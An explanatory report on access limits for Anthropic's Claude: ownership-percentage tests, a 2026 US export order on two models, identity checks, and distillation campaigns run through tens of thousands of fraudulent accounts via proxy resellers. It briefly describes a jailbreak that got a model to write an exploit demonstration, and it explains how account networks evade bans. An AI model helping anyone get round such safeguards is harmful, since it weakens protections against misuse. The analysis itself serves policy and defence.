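One is to multiply the stakes along the chain:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

By this method A owns 36 percent of C, which is roughly A's share of C's profits if every company passes its profits up to its owners. The other method counts B's whole 60 percent stake in C as A's, because A can normally decide how C is run: it can outvote everyone else at B, and B can outvote everyone else at C.

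The two methods give increasingly different results as the chain gets longer. If each company owns 80 percent of the next, multiplication gives the parent 64 percent after two steps, 51.2 percent after three and about 41 percent after four. The parent therefore falls below the 50 percent threshold at the fourth step, despite the large majority holding at every level.

Because A owns at least half of B, the Treasury treats B as blocked. It then counts all of B's 60 percent stake in C, so C is blocked too. Commerce's rule gives the same result.

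Anthropic's 2025 announcement clearly excludes B but doesn't state how to calculate an indirect stake in C. If Anthropic multiplies the stakes, the percentage test doesn't exclude C. Anthropic would probably still refuse C, because the announcement bars companies whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, a group that "includes" the companies above 50 percent. The ban is therefore wider than the percentage test, and A's control of C seems to bring C within it. The November policy's separate reference to control also supports this reading.

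Following majorities is not always the stricter method. Suppose that a restricted owner holds 40 percent of C directly and 49 percent of B, and B holds the other 60 percent of C. Multiplication gives the owner

0.40 + (0.49 × 0.60) = 0.694

or 69.4 percent of C. Under the Treasury's method B's stake doesn't count at all, because the owner has less than half of B. That leaves only the direct 40 percent, and C is not blocked. Anthropic could reach either answer, depending on the method it uses.

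Suppose two unrelated restricted companies each own 30 percent of a third company, and an American investor owns the remaining 40 percent. The Treasury adds the restricted companies' stakes, gets 60 percent and treats the third company as blocked, whether or not its two restricted owners have had any contact. Commerce also adds the stakes.

Anthropic probably also adds owners' stakes together, since its 2025 text refers to ownership by "companies" in unsupported "regions", both in the plural. But it omits the phrase "in the aggregate", which makes the Treasury's rule explicit. Adding stakes also suits the Treasury's purpose better than Anthropic's. Sanctions are meant to keep money from listed people, and two listed people who own 30 percent each receive 60 percent of the profits between them whether or not they cooperate. If the danger is that a foreign government could direct the company,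 two rivals with 30 percent each may be unable to direct anything, so adding their stakes treats two separate actors as one. The case for adding them is stronger if both answer to the same government, which could order them to vote together.

If a joint venture has two equal owners and one of them is restricted, the Treasury and Commerce rules both apply, because each begins at 50 percent. The restricted owner's stake doesn't meet Anthropic's percentage test, which begins above 50 percent, and it isn't a majority stake either, though one more share would make it one.

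The joint venture may still fail the test of control. Equal partners can usually block each other's plans, but neither can impose its own. Their agreement may give one partner the deciding power, for example through a casting vote or the right to choose the chief executive. Anthropic didn't specify in its 2025 announcement whether the power to block counts as control, so a joint venture trying to comply could calculate its percentage correctly and still not know whether it may use Claude.

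| Structure | Treasury | Commerce, when in force | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted A owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of C | C is blocked | C needs a licence where A would | C is probably refused because A controls it; the percentage test is unclear |
| Two restricted owners hold 30% each | Blocked | Licence needed where the owners would need one | Probably refused, if Anthropic adds the stakes |
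| One restricted partner holds exactly 50% | Blocked | Licence needed where the partner would need one | Passes the percentage test; the answer depends on control |

### Control without a majority, and owners nobody can see

A shareholder can often control a company with less than half the shares. If the owners of only 75 percent of the shares vote, a shareholder with 40 percent casts more than half the votes. Some companies also issue shares with extra votes. A founder with 15 percent of the shares, each carrying ten votes, has about 64 percent of the votes if all the other shares carry one. A 50 percent test based on the number of shares would miss both owners.

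A control test can catch them, but it often requires a judgement on which informed people disagree. For example, the largest shareholder of Pirelli, the Italian tyre maker, was the Chinese state company Sinochem, which held about 37 percent. In April 2025 Pirelli's board concluded that Sinochem no longer controlled the company, but directors nominated by Sinochem objected. An AI developer will not settle such a question with an application form when the board of a large listed company can't agree on the answer.

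Neither test works well when the owner on paper holds shares for someone else. Such a nominee may have a legitimate role, as when a bank holds shares for its clients. But if a restricted company owns 45 percent of a business in its own name and another 15 percent through a friendly nominee, the records show a minority stake when the company really has a majority. The words "directly or indirectly" cover the hidden 15 percent in principle, but Anthropic would have to find out about the arrangement first. The same problem arises when a restricted parent sells shares to get below the threshold. A real sale should free the subsidiary from the restriction, while a sale with a private promise to return the shares should not, and the two can look the same in a company register.

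Many ownership registers lack the information needed to apply the rule, even when companies are honest. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to its federal register. British and European registers generally cover people who hold more than about a quarter of a company. If three restricted owners held 20 percent each, they would together hold 60 percent, and the register might list none of them. A rule that adds small stakes together therefore needs the full list of shareholders, which usually only the company can provide.

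Under Commerce's rule, an exporter who knew that a customer had a listed owner, but couldn't find out how large the stake was, had to resolve the question or get a licence before shipping. A large minority stake or shared directors did not automatically trigger the rule, but they were a warning sign that called for further enquiries. Anthropic could treat incomplete records the same way. This would catch more hidden owners, but it would also delay or lose honest customers in countries where the records are poor.

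### Subsidiaries that run themselves

The opposite mistake is to refuse a subsidiary that is independent in everything but ownership. The Chinese group Geely owns most of Volvo Cars, which is based in Sweden, listed in Stockholm and accountable to other shareholders too. Under the rule as written, Anthropic would refuse Volvo Cars unless it made an exception. An engineer in Gothenburg would lose access because of who owns her employer, even though her work and location haven't changed since Ford owned the company.

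Anthropic answers that a subsidiary's good intentions don't protect it from legal pressure on its parent. This is a fair point about most subsidiaries. A majority owner can usually replace directors who refuse to cooperate, so their present independence is weak evidence of what the company would do under a government order. The argument is less convincing where something other than the directors' goodwill limits the parent's control. For instance, the US Defense Department can let a foreign-owned contractor do classified work if the parent hands its voting rights to approved American citizens. The parent keeps its investment but gives up most of its say in running the business.

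Commerce's rule let affiliates ask for an exclusion, and a company can leave the scope of the Treasury's rule if its blocked owners really sell enough shares. Anthropic's announcement describes no comparable way for a subsidiary to prove its independence. Without such a procedure, a merge error is likely to last. Outsiders also can't easily tell how common these errors are. Anthropic had released no total for account closures when the November policy took effect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

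### A fixed percentage or a control test

The main argument for a fixed percentage is that a company can check its own status before applying. If the developer has published its method, a finance director with the full list of shareholders can work out the answer in an afternoon. Two reviewers with the same documents should agree, and a refused company can point to any figure that is wrong. The developer can also apply the test to thousands of customers without studying each company's boardroom politics. Reviewers who only check a number have less room to act on vague suspicions about foreign-sounding names.

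The argument for a control test is that Anthropic says its concern is control, and the difference between 50 and 51 percent has little to do with whether a parent can order its subsidiary to hand over data. With a published threshold, restricted owners also know exactly how far they must reduce their stakes, and they may keep their influence by other means. A control test lets the developer respond to such arrangements, but it creates uncertainty for companies. For example, a start-up with a 30 percent Chinese investor who has a board seat can't be sure whether to build its product on Claude.

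Anthropic now uses both a percentage test and a control test, which is reasonable if they serve different purposes. Meeting the ownership threshold could create a presumption that a company belongs to a restricted group, which the company could rebut with evidence of real independence. Below the threshold, signs of control could prompt Anthropic to ask questions before refusing access, much as a large minority stake prompts questions under Commerce's rule. Anthropic could remove much of the remaining doubt by publishing a page of worked examples, as the Treasury has for its own rule, showing how it counts chains of ownership, adds stakes together and treats equal partners.

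## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals and Claude's identity checks

Anthropic's ownership rule applies to companies, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to apply a nationality rule to individuals. Anthropic switched off its two newest models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users the rule covered. The government then restored some access through a list of approved organisations, and dropped the order four days later.

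### The order and its withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 blocked fewer of these requests, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive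 to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specifics, but understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit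 one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company ran that test itself, after losing two products over the claim. The government has not given a fuller account. When a congresswoman questioned the head of Commerce's export bureau in July, he said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but that the evaluators worked elsewhere in the department, S&P Global reported.

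A jailbreak is an odd reason to sort users by nationality, since an American criminal could use the same technique as a Russian one. Commerce probably used nationality because it chose to act under export control law, which gives it power over what foreigners receive but little over what a US company supplies to a citizen inside the country.

Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Daily talks followed, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", including those on deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that it said blocked the Amazon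 technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, one of the conditions that the German broadcaster DW listed from the letter. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

### How a release inside the country becomes an export

US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. A company that emails the design of a controlled machine to a factory in Brazil has exported technology. If it shows the same design to a Brazilian engineer at its office in Ohio, the rules treat that as an export to Brazil too, called a deemed export. The Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) defines a deemed export as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and assigns the export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

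"Foreign person" is narrower than "foreigner". The working definition in Boston College's *Key Definitions* counts US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum as US persons, along with any company incorporated in the United States. The American subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore a US person under this definition, though Anthropic's own ownership rule would exclude it.

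Suppose an engineer was born in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in Boston on a temporary visa. Releasing controlled technology to her counts as an export to Canada, because her Canadian citizenship is the more recent. Under the separate rules for military goods, it would count as an export to both Iran and Canada. If she gets a green card, it no longer counts as an export. The *Deemed exports* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, tells companies to ask the bureau in unclear cases. The bureau then looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. The rules also apply abroad, so a German firm that gives controlled American technology to an Indian temporary worker may need a licence as if it were sending the technology to India.

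Ordinarily, much depends on which country a person belongs to, but the June order covered every foreign person, whatever their country. Commerce normally uses such letters to impose licence requirements for particular counterparties, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited is tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, and a worldwide requirement on that basis had no precedent. The result was close to a merge error, since a nurse in Toronto lost access because of what a military intelligence service in another country might do.

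It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as receiving it. A Fable 5 user sends requests and gets answers but never sees the source code or the weights (the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's design, make up the working model). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce has usually reserved "release" for handing over something that reveals the technology itself, and has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from the bureau, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software similarly. It adds that a bill in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

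Commerce could answer that a determined user can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The essay responds that people can also reverse-engineer a finished program's source code, with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another defence, that individual answers might be controlled technology if somebody needs them to develop a controlled item. But the letter named the models and no controlled items of that kind.

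Under the published rules, the critics seem to have the better case for ordinary users. Their case is weaker for Anthropic employees who handle the weights, because access to weights is probably a release of technology. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### Why an account cannot settle nationality

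Anthropic switched off both models for Americans as well because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Suppose that the security firm's 200 analysts include 170 US citizens, 12 green card holders and 18 people on temporary work visas. The order would have required Anthropic to allow the first two groups, 182 analysts in all, and refuse the other 18. But Anthropic's contract is with the firm, an American company that is itself a US person. If Anthropic decided by account, it would have to give all 200 analysts the same answer, which would be wrong for either 18 of them or 182.

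Account information doesn't help much in establishing a user's citizenship. A login may come with only a name and a work email address, and requests sent with an API key may come from a product whose users Anthropic doesn't know. Network addresses would have helped with the part of the order that covered everyone outside the United States, including Americans, but they can't distinguish a US citizen from a foreign national in the same Chicago office.

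Collecting passports wouldn't have been enough either. An analyst with a Chinese passport could use the models if they had a green card but not if they had a work visa, so Anthropic would have had to see each analyst's immigration papers. It already ran an identity check on some users, but that check accepted driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship.

Employers are in a much better position to check nationality, because US companies have to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Anthropic could in principle have asked each business customer to certify which staff were US persons. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.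 But nobody could have set up such a system for every customer in 90 minutes, and it would not have covered individual subscribers, who have no employer to vouch for them.

### The move from persons to a list of organisations

Commerce's letter of 26 June partially restored access to Mythos 5 through a named list, which Anthropic could check. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) both quote the letter as saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". The same sentence exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Neither outlet printed the annex, but Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

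Under the first letter, Anthropic had to check whether each user was a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with protected status. The second letter required it to check whether the user's employer was on the list. If the 200-analyst firm was in Annex A, its 18 analysts on work visas could use Mythos 5 too. Nobody had to establish their nationality, because Commerce had approved the firm as a whole and the firm knew who its employees were. OpenAI's approved companies similarly choose their own Daybreak users.

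The same engineer could therefore be eligible at one electricity company and ineligible at another. An all-American team at an unlisted company still had no access, even though the June order had never required a licence for US persons inside the country. Without a workable nationality check, Anthropic had no quick way to apply that exemption, and it restored access only for the approved set.

A list of organisations is easy to apply, but it treats everyone inside a listed organisation as trustworthy. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Mythos 5 would have had reason to recruit somebody at one of the hundred institutions, and that person's nationality would no longer have mattered. The nationality rule had offered only partial protection against this, because an intelligence service can recruit Americans too.

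The wording also does not settle who belongs to each organisation. "Employees" would not normally include independent contractors or university students, and the quoted passage does not mention subsidiaries. The annex may have dealt with some of this. The published accounts of the letter give no criteria for inclusion on the list and no procedure for an organisation that Commerce left off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

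Before the list existed, officials were worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor. If that was a large part of the problem, a list of approved organisations addresses it more directly than a ban on every foreigner. OpenAI did something similar on the same day, releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

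After 30 June, Anthropic needed no licence for either model, but it still restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It wrote that it was coordinating with the government on adding more American and foreign partners.

### How Claude's identity checks work

Anthropic was already checking some people's identity documents when the order arrived, so the order can't be why it introduced the checks. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) described their effect on Chinese users on 16 April, eight weeks before Lutnick's letter. Some later accounts make the order look like the cause. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов* (2026), for example, dates the first news of the checks to June, when Anthropic announced a new privacy policy covering them. That policy took effect on 8 July, after the government had withdrawn the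 order. Anthropic may have widened the checks because of the order, but it hasn't said so.

Most users never see an identity check. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says checks can happen when somebody uses certain unspecified capabilities, during routine "platform integrity" checks, and as part of other safety and compliance measures. EconoTimes reported that accessing Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it without authorisation can lead to a check, and The Insider mentioned suspicious activity and occasional random selection.

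The user must photograph an original, unexpired passport, driving licence or national identity card that includes a photo. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents. It may also ask for a live selfie. Persona, which also checks documents for OpenAI, handles the process, and its system makes a template of the face to compare with the document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Users get several attempts and can write to Anthropic if all of them fail. People whose accounts Anthropic has banned can use a separate appeal form.

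The privacy policy's section on verification applies to the individual Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. By the end of August Anthropic had added a check for organisations. A representative gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and then shows personal identification. The requirements on the help page don't include a list of owners, so a company could pass the check without Anthropic learning whether it meets the 50 percent rule.

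Like OpenAI's check, Anthropic's links an account to a person only at the moment of verification. The help page sets no limit on how many accounts one person may verify, and Anthropic hasn't published a rule for combining the usage of accounts verified with the same document. TechNode predicted that older accounts could become valuable once new users faced real-name checks. If an owner sold one, Anthropic would know at most who had opened it.

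### Privacy objections and Anthropic's reply

Users objected to the checks from the start. TechNode raised the concern that Chinese users would be sending passport images and live facial data to an American company at a time of political tension, and that the consequences of a leak would be hard to predict. Others objected to Persona itself. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then backed out after its users complained.

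Anthropic says on the help page that it doesn't train models on identity data, doesn't share the data for marketing and asks only for what it needs. Persona holds the encrypted document and selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic is the "data controller", which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it.

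This addresses the fear that a passport photo might end up in a training set. It is less reassuring about governments, because Anthropic's exception for valid legal demands means that American officials could see a Chinese or Russian user's passport.

Anthropic also runs an age check that collects much less data. According to *Age assurance on Claude*, a different company, Yoti, deletes the selfie and any document as soon as it has determined the user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. A similar design might work for a simple check, such as whether somebody lives in a supported country. It would work less well for spotting one person behind several accounts, because Anthropic or Persona would have to keep some data to compare.

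### The complaints from Russian and Chinese passport holders

In late October 2026 several Russians reported that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who used Claude for work and was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a country Anthropic supports. Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days before the ban and gave him no explanation. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team wrote that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter didn't specify a rule, and nobody has independently authenticated it, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans*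 (2026).

Chinese users reported mixed results. Some passed with Chinese passports and kept using Claude. EconoTimes described one subscriber whose passport Anthropic accepted before revoking access, and another who was approved on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account. The revised regional policy also took effect on 12 November, but it is unclear whether the two events are connected.

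Anthropic says openly that it checks identities and gives general reasons, but it had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report on 29 October. Anthropic's regional policy lists places and doesn't mention citizenship. An earlier version of the help page, from May, listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban, which also concerns where people are.

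Some Chinese passports passed, so the reports don't fit a simple ban on passports from unsupported countries. Some users also verified themselves with Russian driving licences, according to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*. The man in New Zealand lost his account, so location alone doesn't fit the reports either. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes the opposite case, a man who said he used Claude from inside Russia through a VPN (which disguises a user's location). Anthropic banned him after he showed his passport, then restored his account about three hours after he appealed.

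The most likely explanation is that a passport from an unsupported country is one warning sign among several, which would match the letter about "signals". But users describe bans within moments of the upload, which leaves little time for staff to review the case unless they had started earlier. All of this comes from a few people who chose to post about their experience, and those whom Anthropic approved without problems had less reason to post.

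Much of the confusion comes from three facts about a person that often, but not always, coincide: nationality (the country they are a citizen of), residence (where they live) and location (where they are when they use the service). The June order and Claude's regional rules combine these differently, as the following cases show. The last column assumes that no other restriction, such as the ownership rule, applies.

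| Person | June order | Claude's published regional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen in Auckland on a four-year visa | Barred | Eligible |
| Chinese citizen in Texas with a green card | Allowed | Eligible |
| Canadian citizen in Chicago on a work visa | Barred | Eligible |
| US citizen living in Moscow | Barred, because the models would leave the country | Not eligible |
| Russian citizen living in Moscow | Barred | Not eligible |

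The Russian in Auckland and the Russian in Moscow would show Persona the same kind of passport. If Anthropic treats that passport as evidence of residence, it will usually be right, because most Russians live in Russia, but it will misjudge those who have left. A visa, lease or tax document would distinguish the two cases, but the help page lists none of these.

The published rules are also vague about travellers. EconoTimes uses both "location" and "residence" for the test in the November policy. A Beijing resident on a week's holiday in Singapore is in a supported place but lives in an unsupported one. On a literal reading, a Singapore resident visiting Beijing loses access until they return.

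## The distillation campaigns Anthropic traced across 24,000 accounts

An identity document can connect one account with one person, but it helps little when an actor runs thousands of accounts under false names. Anthropic has had to connect such accounts by their payments and by the origin and content of their requests. Its largest published cases concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects when a competitor covertly distills Claude.

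Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China, so the laboratories used proxy resellers, businesses that pass their customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts they control. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

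The laboratories used Claude models that were on general sale, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. The campaigns still matter for access tiers because Anthropic argues that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so someone who distilled a restricted model could give its capabilities to people the developer had never vetted.

### Limits per account

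The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each if the total was 16 million, or about 690 using the sum of the figures for the three laboratories. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. An account with 670 exchanges would average about 22 a day over 30 days, or about seven a day over 90 days, and a programmer can send that many in a morning.

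The earlier example threshold of 1,000 requests per account per month would therefore have missed the average account, even if that account had sent everything in one month. To hold the whole operation to a million exchanges, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to about 42 in total, which would have made Claude useless to most honest customers. If Anthropic had instead counted the accounts as one actor, they would have reached a shared limit of 1,000 in about eight minutes, assuming they sent their 16 million exchanges evenly over 90 days.

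The number of exchanges per account differed greatly between laboratories. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. That leaves an average of about 570 per account for the other two laboratories. A limit per account might have slowed Moonshot while barely affecting the others.

Later campaigns varied even more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The table compares the cases that have usable account numbers with the February total.

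| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | About 7 to 22, if it lasted 30 to 90 days |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
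| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |

A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have cut Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day by almost 90 percent, but it would not have affected the average account in any other row.

The first set of Alibaba figures comes from Anthropic's June letter to two US senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September report gives over 151 million exchanges for May to July, and describes one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size. The different periods may explain the gap in exchanges. Anthropic doesn't explain why the account numbers differ, so even its own count of Alibaba's accounts is uncertain.

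### The evidence that linked the accounts

Anthropic's evidence for the February claims falls into six kinds, and each has innocent explanations too.

| Evidence | What Anthropic reported | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | One party pays for several accounts | A company card, or a reseller paying for unrelated customers |
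| Network | Related IP addresses and other shared infrastructure | Requests passed through the same equipment | An office, a campus or a commercial VPN |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | One person or program directs the accounts | Deadlines, or software that runs at fixed hours |
| Content | Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts | The accounts share a template or a purpose | A popular public template, or a standard test of AI models |
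| Request metadata | Details matched senior Moonshot staff and specific DeepSeek researchers | A particular person or employer is involved | False details, or staff acting on their own |
| Partner reports | Other companies saw the same actors and behaviour | Separate records point to the same group | A partner that relied on Anthropic's own findings |

Payment, network, timing and content can show that accounts belong together, but they usually don't identify who is behind them. To identify who was, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the information that accompanies a request besides its text. Anthropic doesn't specify which metadata it used, presumably because this would help the next campaign. Metadata pointing to named staff is probably the strongest evidence against DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the hardest for an outsider to check. A researcher's name wouldn't prove by itself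 that the employer ordered the work, though few employees would send 3.4 million requests on their own initiative.

Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if accounts that already share prompts and infrastructure all switch together.

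Several kinds of evidence that accounts belong to one actor are better than one only if they could be wrong for different reasons. Two colleagues may share a payment card, an office network and a prompt template because they work at the same company. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts it linked by more than one kind of evidence.

### Replies and outside evidence

None of the three accused laboratories had responded publicly to the February claims when TechInformed published its report. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

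China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar claims by the US government on 9 September. Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that a spokesperson called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. That is a fair defence of distillation, but it doesn't address whether the laboratories used false accounts.

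The ministry was responding to a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that six named companies, including the three from February, had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models.

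The advisory supports the general accusation but does little to verify Anthropic's account figures. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models each company distilled, but not the accounts involved or the evidence tying the company to the distillation. Some of its dates also conflict. The agencies place DeepSeek's extraction between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of distilled models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025.

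OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw a lack of evidence for a narrower American claim, that Moonshot had distilled a US model to build Kimi K3.

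Reports from several companies and the agencies make it likely that large campaigns took place. But the companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for stricter export controls. Anthropic is the only source for the number of accounts and how they were divided among the laboratories.

### The operator, its customers and the laboratory

When two accounts are linked, the same business may operate them or the same customer may use them. A proxy reseller controls its accounts, but its customers, who may have nothing to do with one another, write the requests. A laboratory can be one of those customers, and it can buy from several resellers.

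The network of more than 20,000 accounts carried unrelated customers' requests along with the distillation traffic. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Many actors can share even a single account. While investigating possible biological misuse, Anthropic found a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. If Anthropic had treated the account as one person, it would have attributed that research to the other customers too.

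Suppose a reseller's accounts carry 10 million requests a month: 4 million for laboratory A, 1 million for laboratory B and 5 million for ordinary programmers. Laboratory A sends another 3 million through a second reseller. If a provider groups accounts by operator, it counts 10 million for the first reseller and may blame them all on laboratory A. The provider can find A's correct total, 7 million, only by separating the requests within each account and adding A's share across both resellers.

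According to Anthropic, during the ten-day campaign listed in the table, Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as though Kimi had written them. One customer, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic. The engineer wrote some of the requests but was not part of the campaign, so treating the engineer and Moonshot as one actor would be a merge error.

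The opposite problem arises with MiniMax, which Anthropic claims set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Here the reseller and the laboratory are one actor, and a provider that treated them as two would make a split error. Anthropic's ownership rule would presumably exclude the shell company, but only after someone discovered that MiniMax owned it.

Some resellers use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. If a provider links all accounts that carry a reseller's traffic, it will include those companies, and a ban would punish them even though they bought nothing from the reseller. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Linking accounts could lead Anthropic to whoever collected the transcripts, but it might not lead to SenseTime, which didn't need an account to buy them.

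Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Its regional rules already excluded these laboratories, so a formal ban on the organisation adds little, but attribution lets Anthropic act simultaneously against all the accounts it has linked to a laboratory. The effect may not last. After Anthropic banned a platform that served life-science researchers in unsupported regions, the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

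### What false links cost

A provider that links accounts by their behaviour has to make an enormous number of comparisons. With *N* accounts there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. For a million accounts, that is

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion pairs.

Among a million accounts, a linking test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a billion produces about 500 wrong links. At one in a million, it produces about 500,000. Each link connects two accounts, so each account has one wrong link on average.

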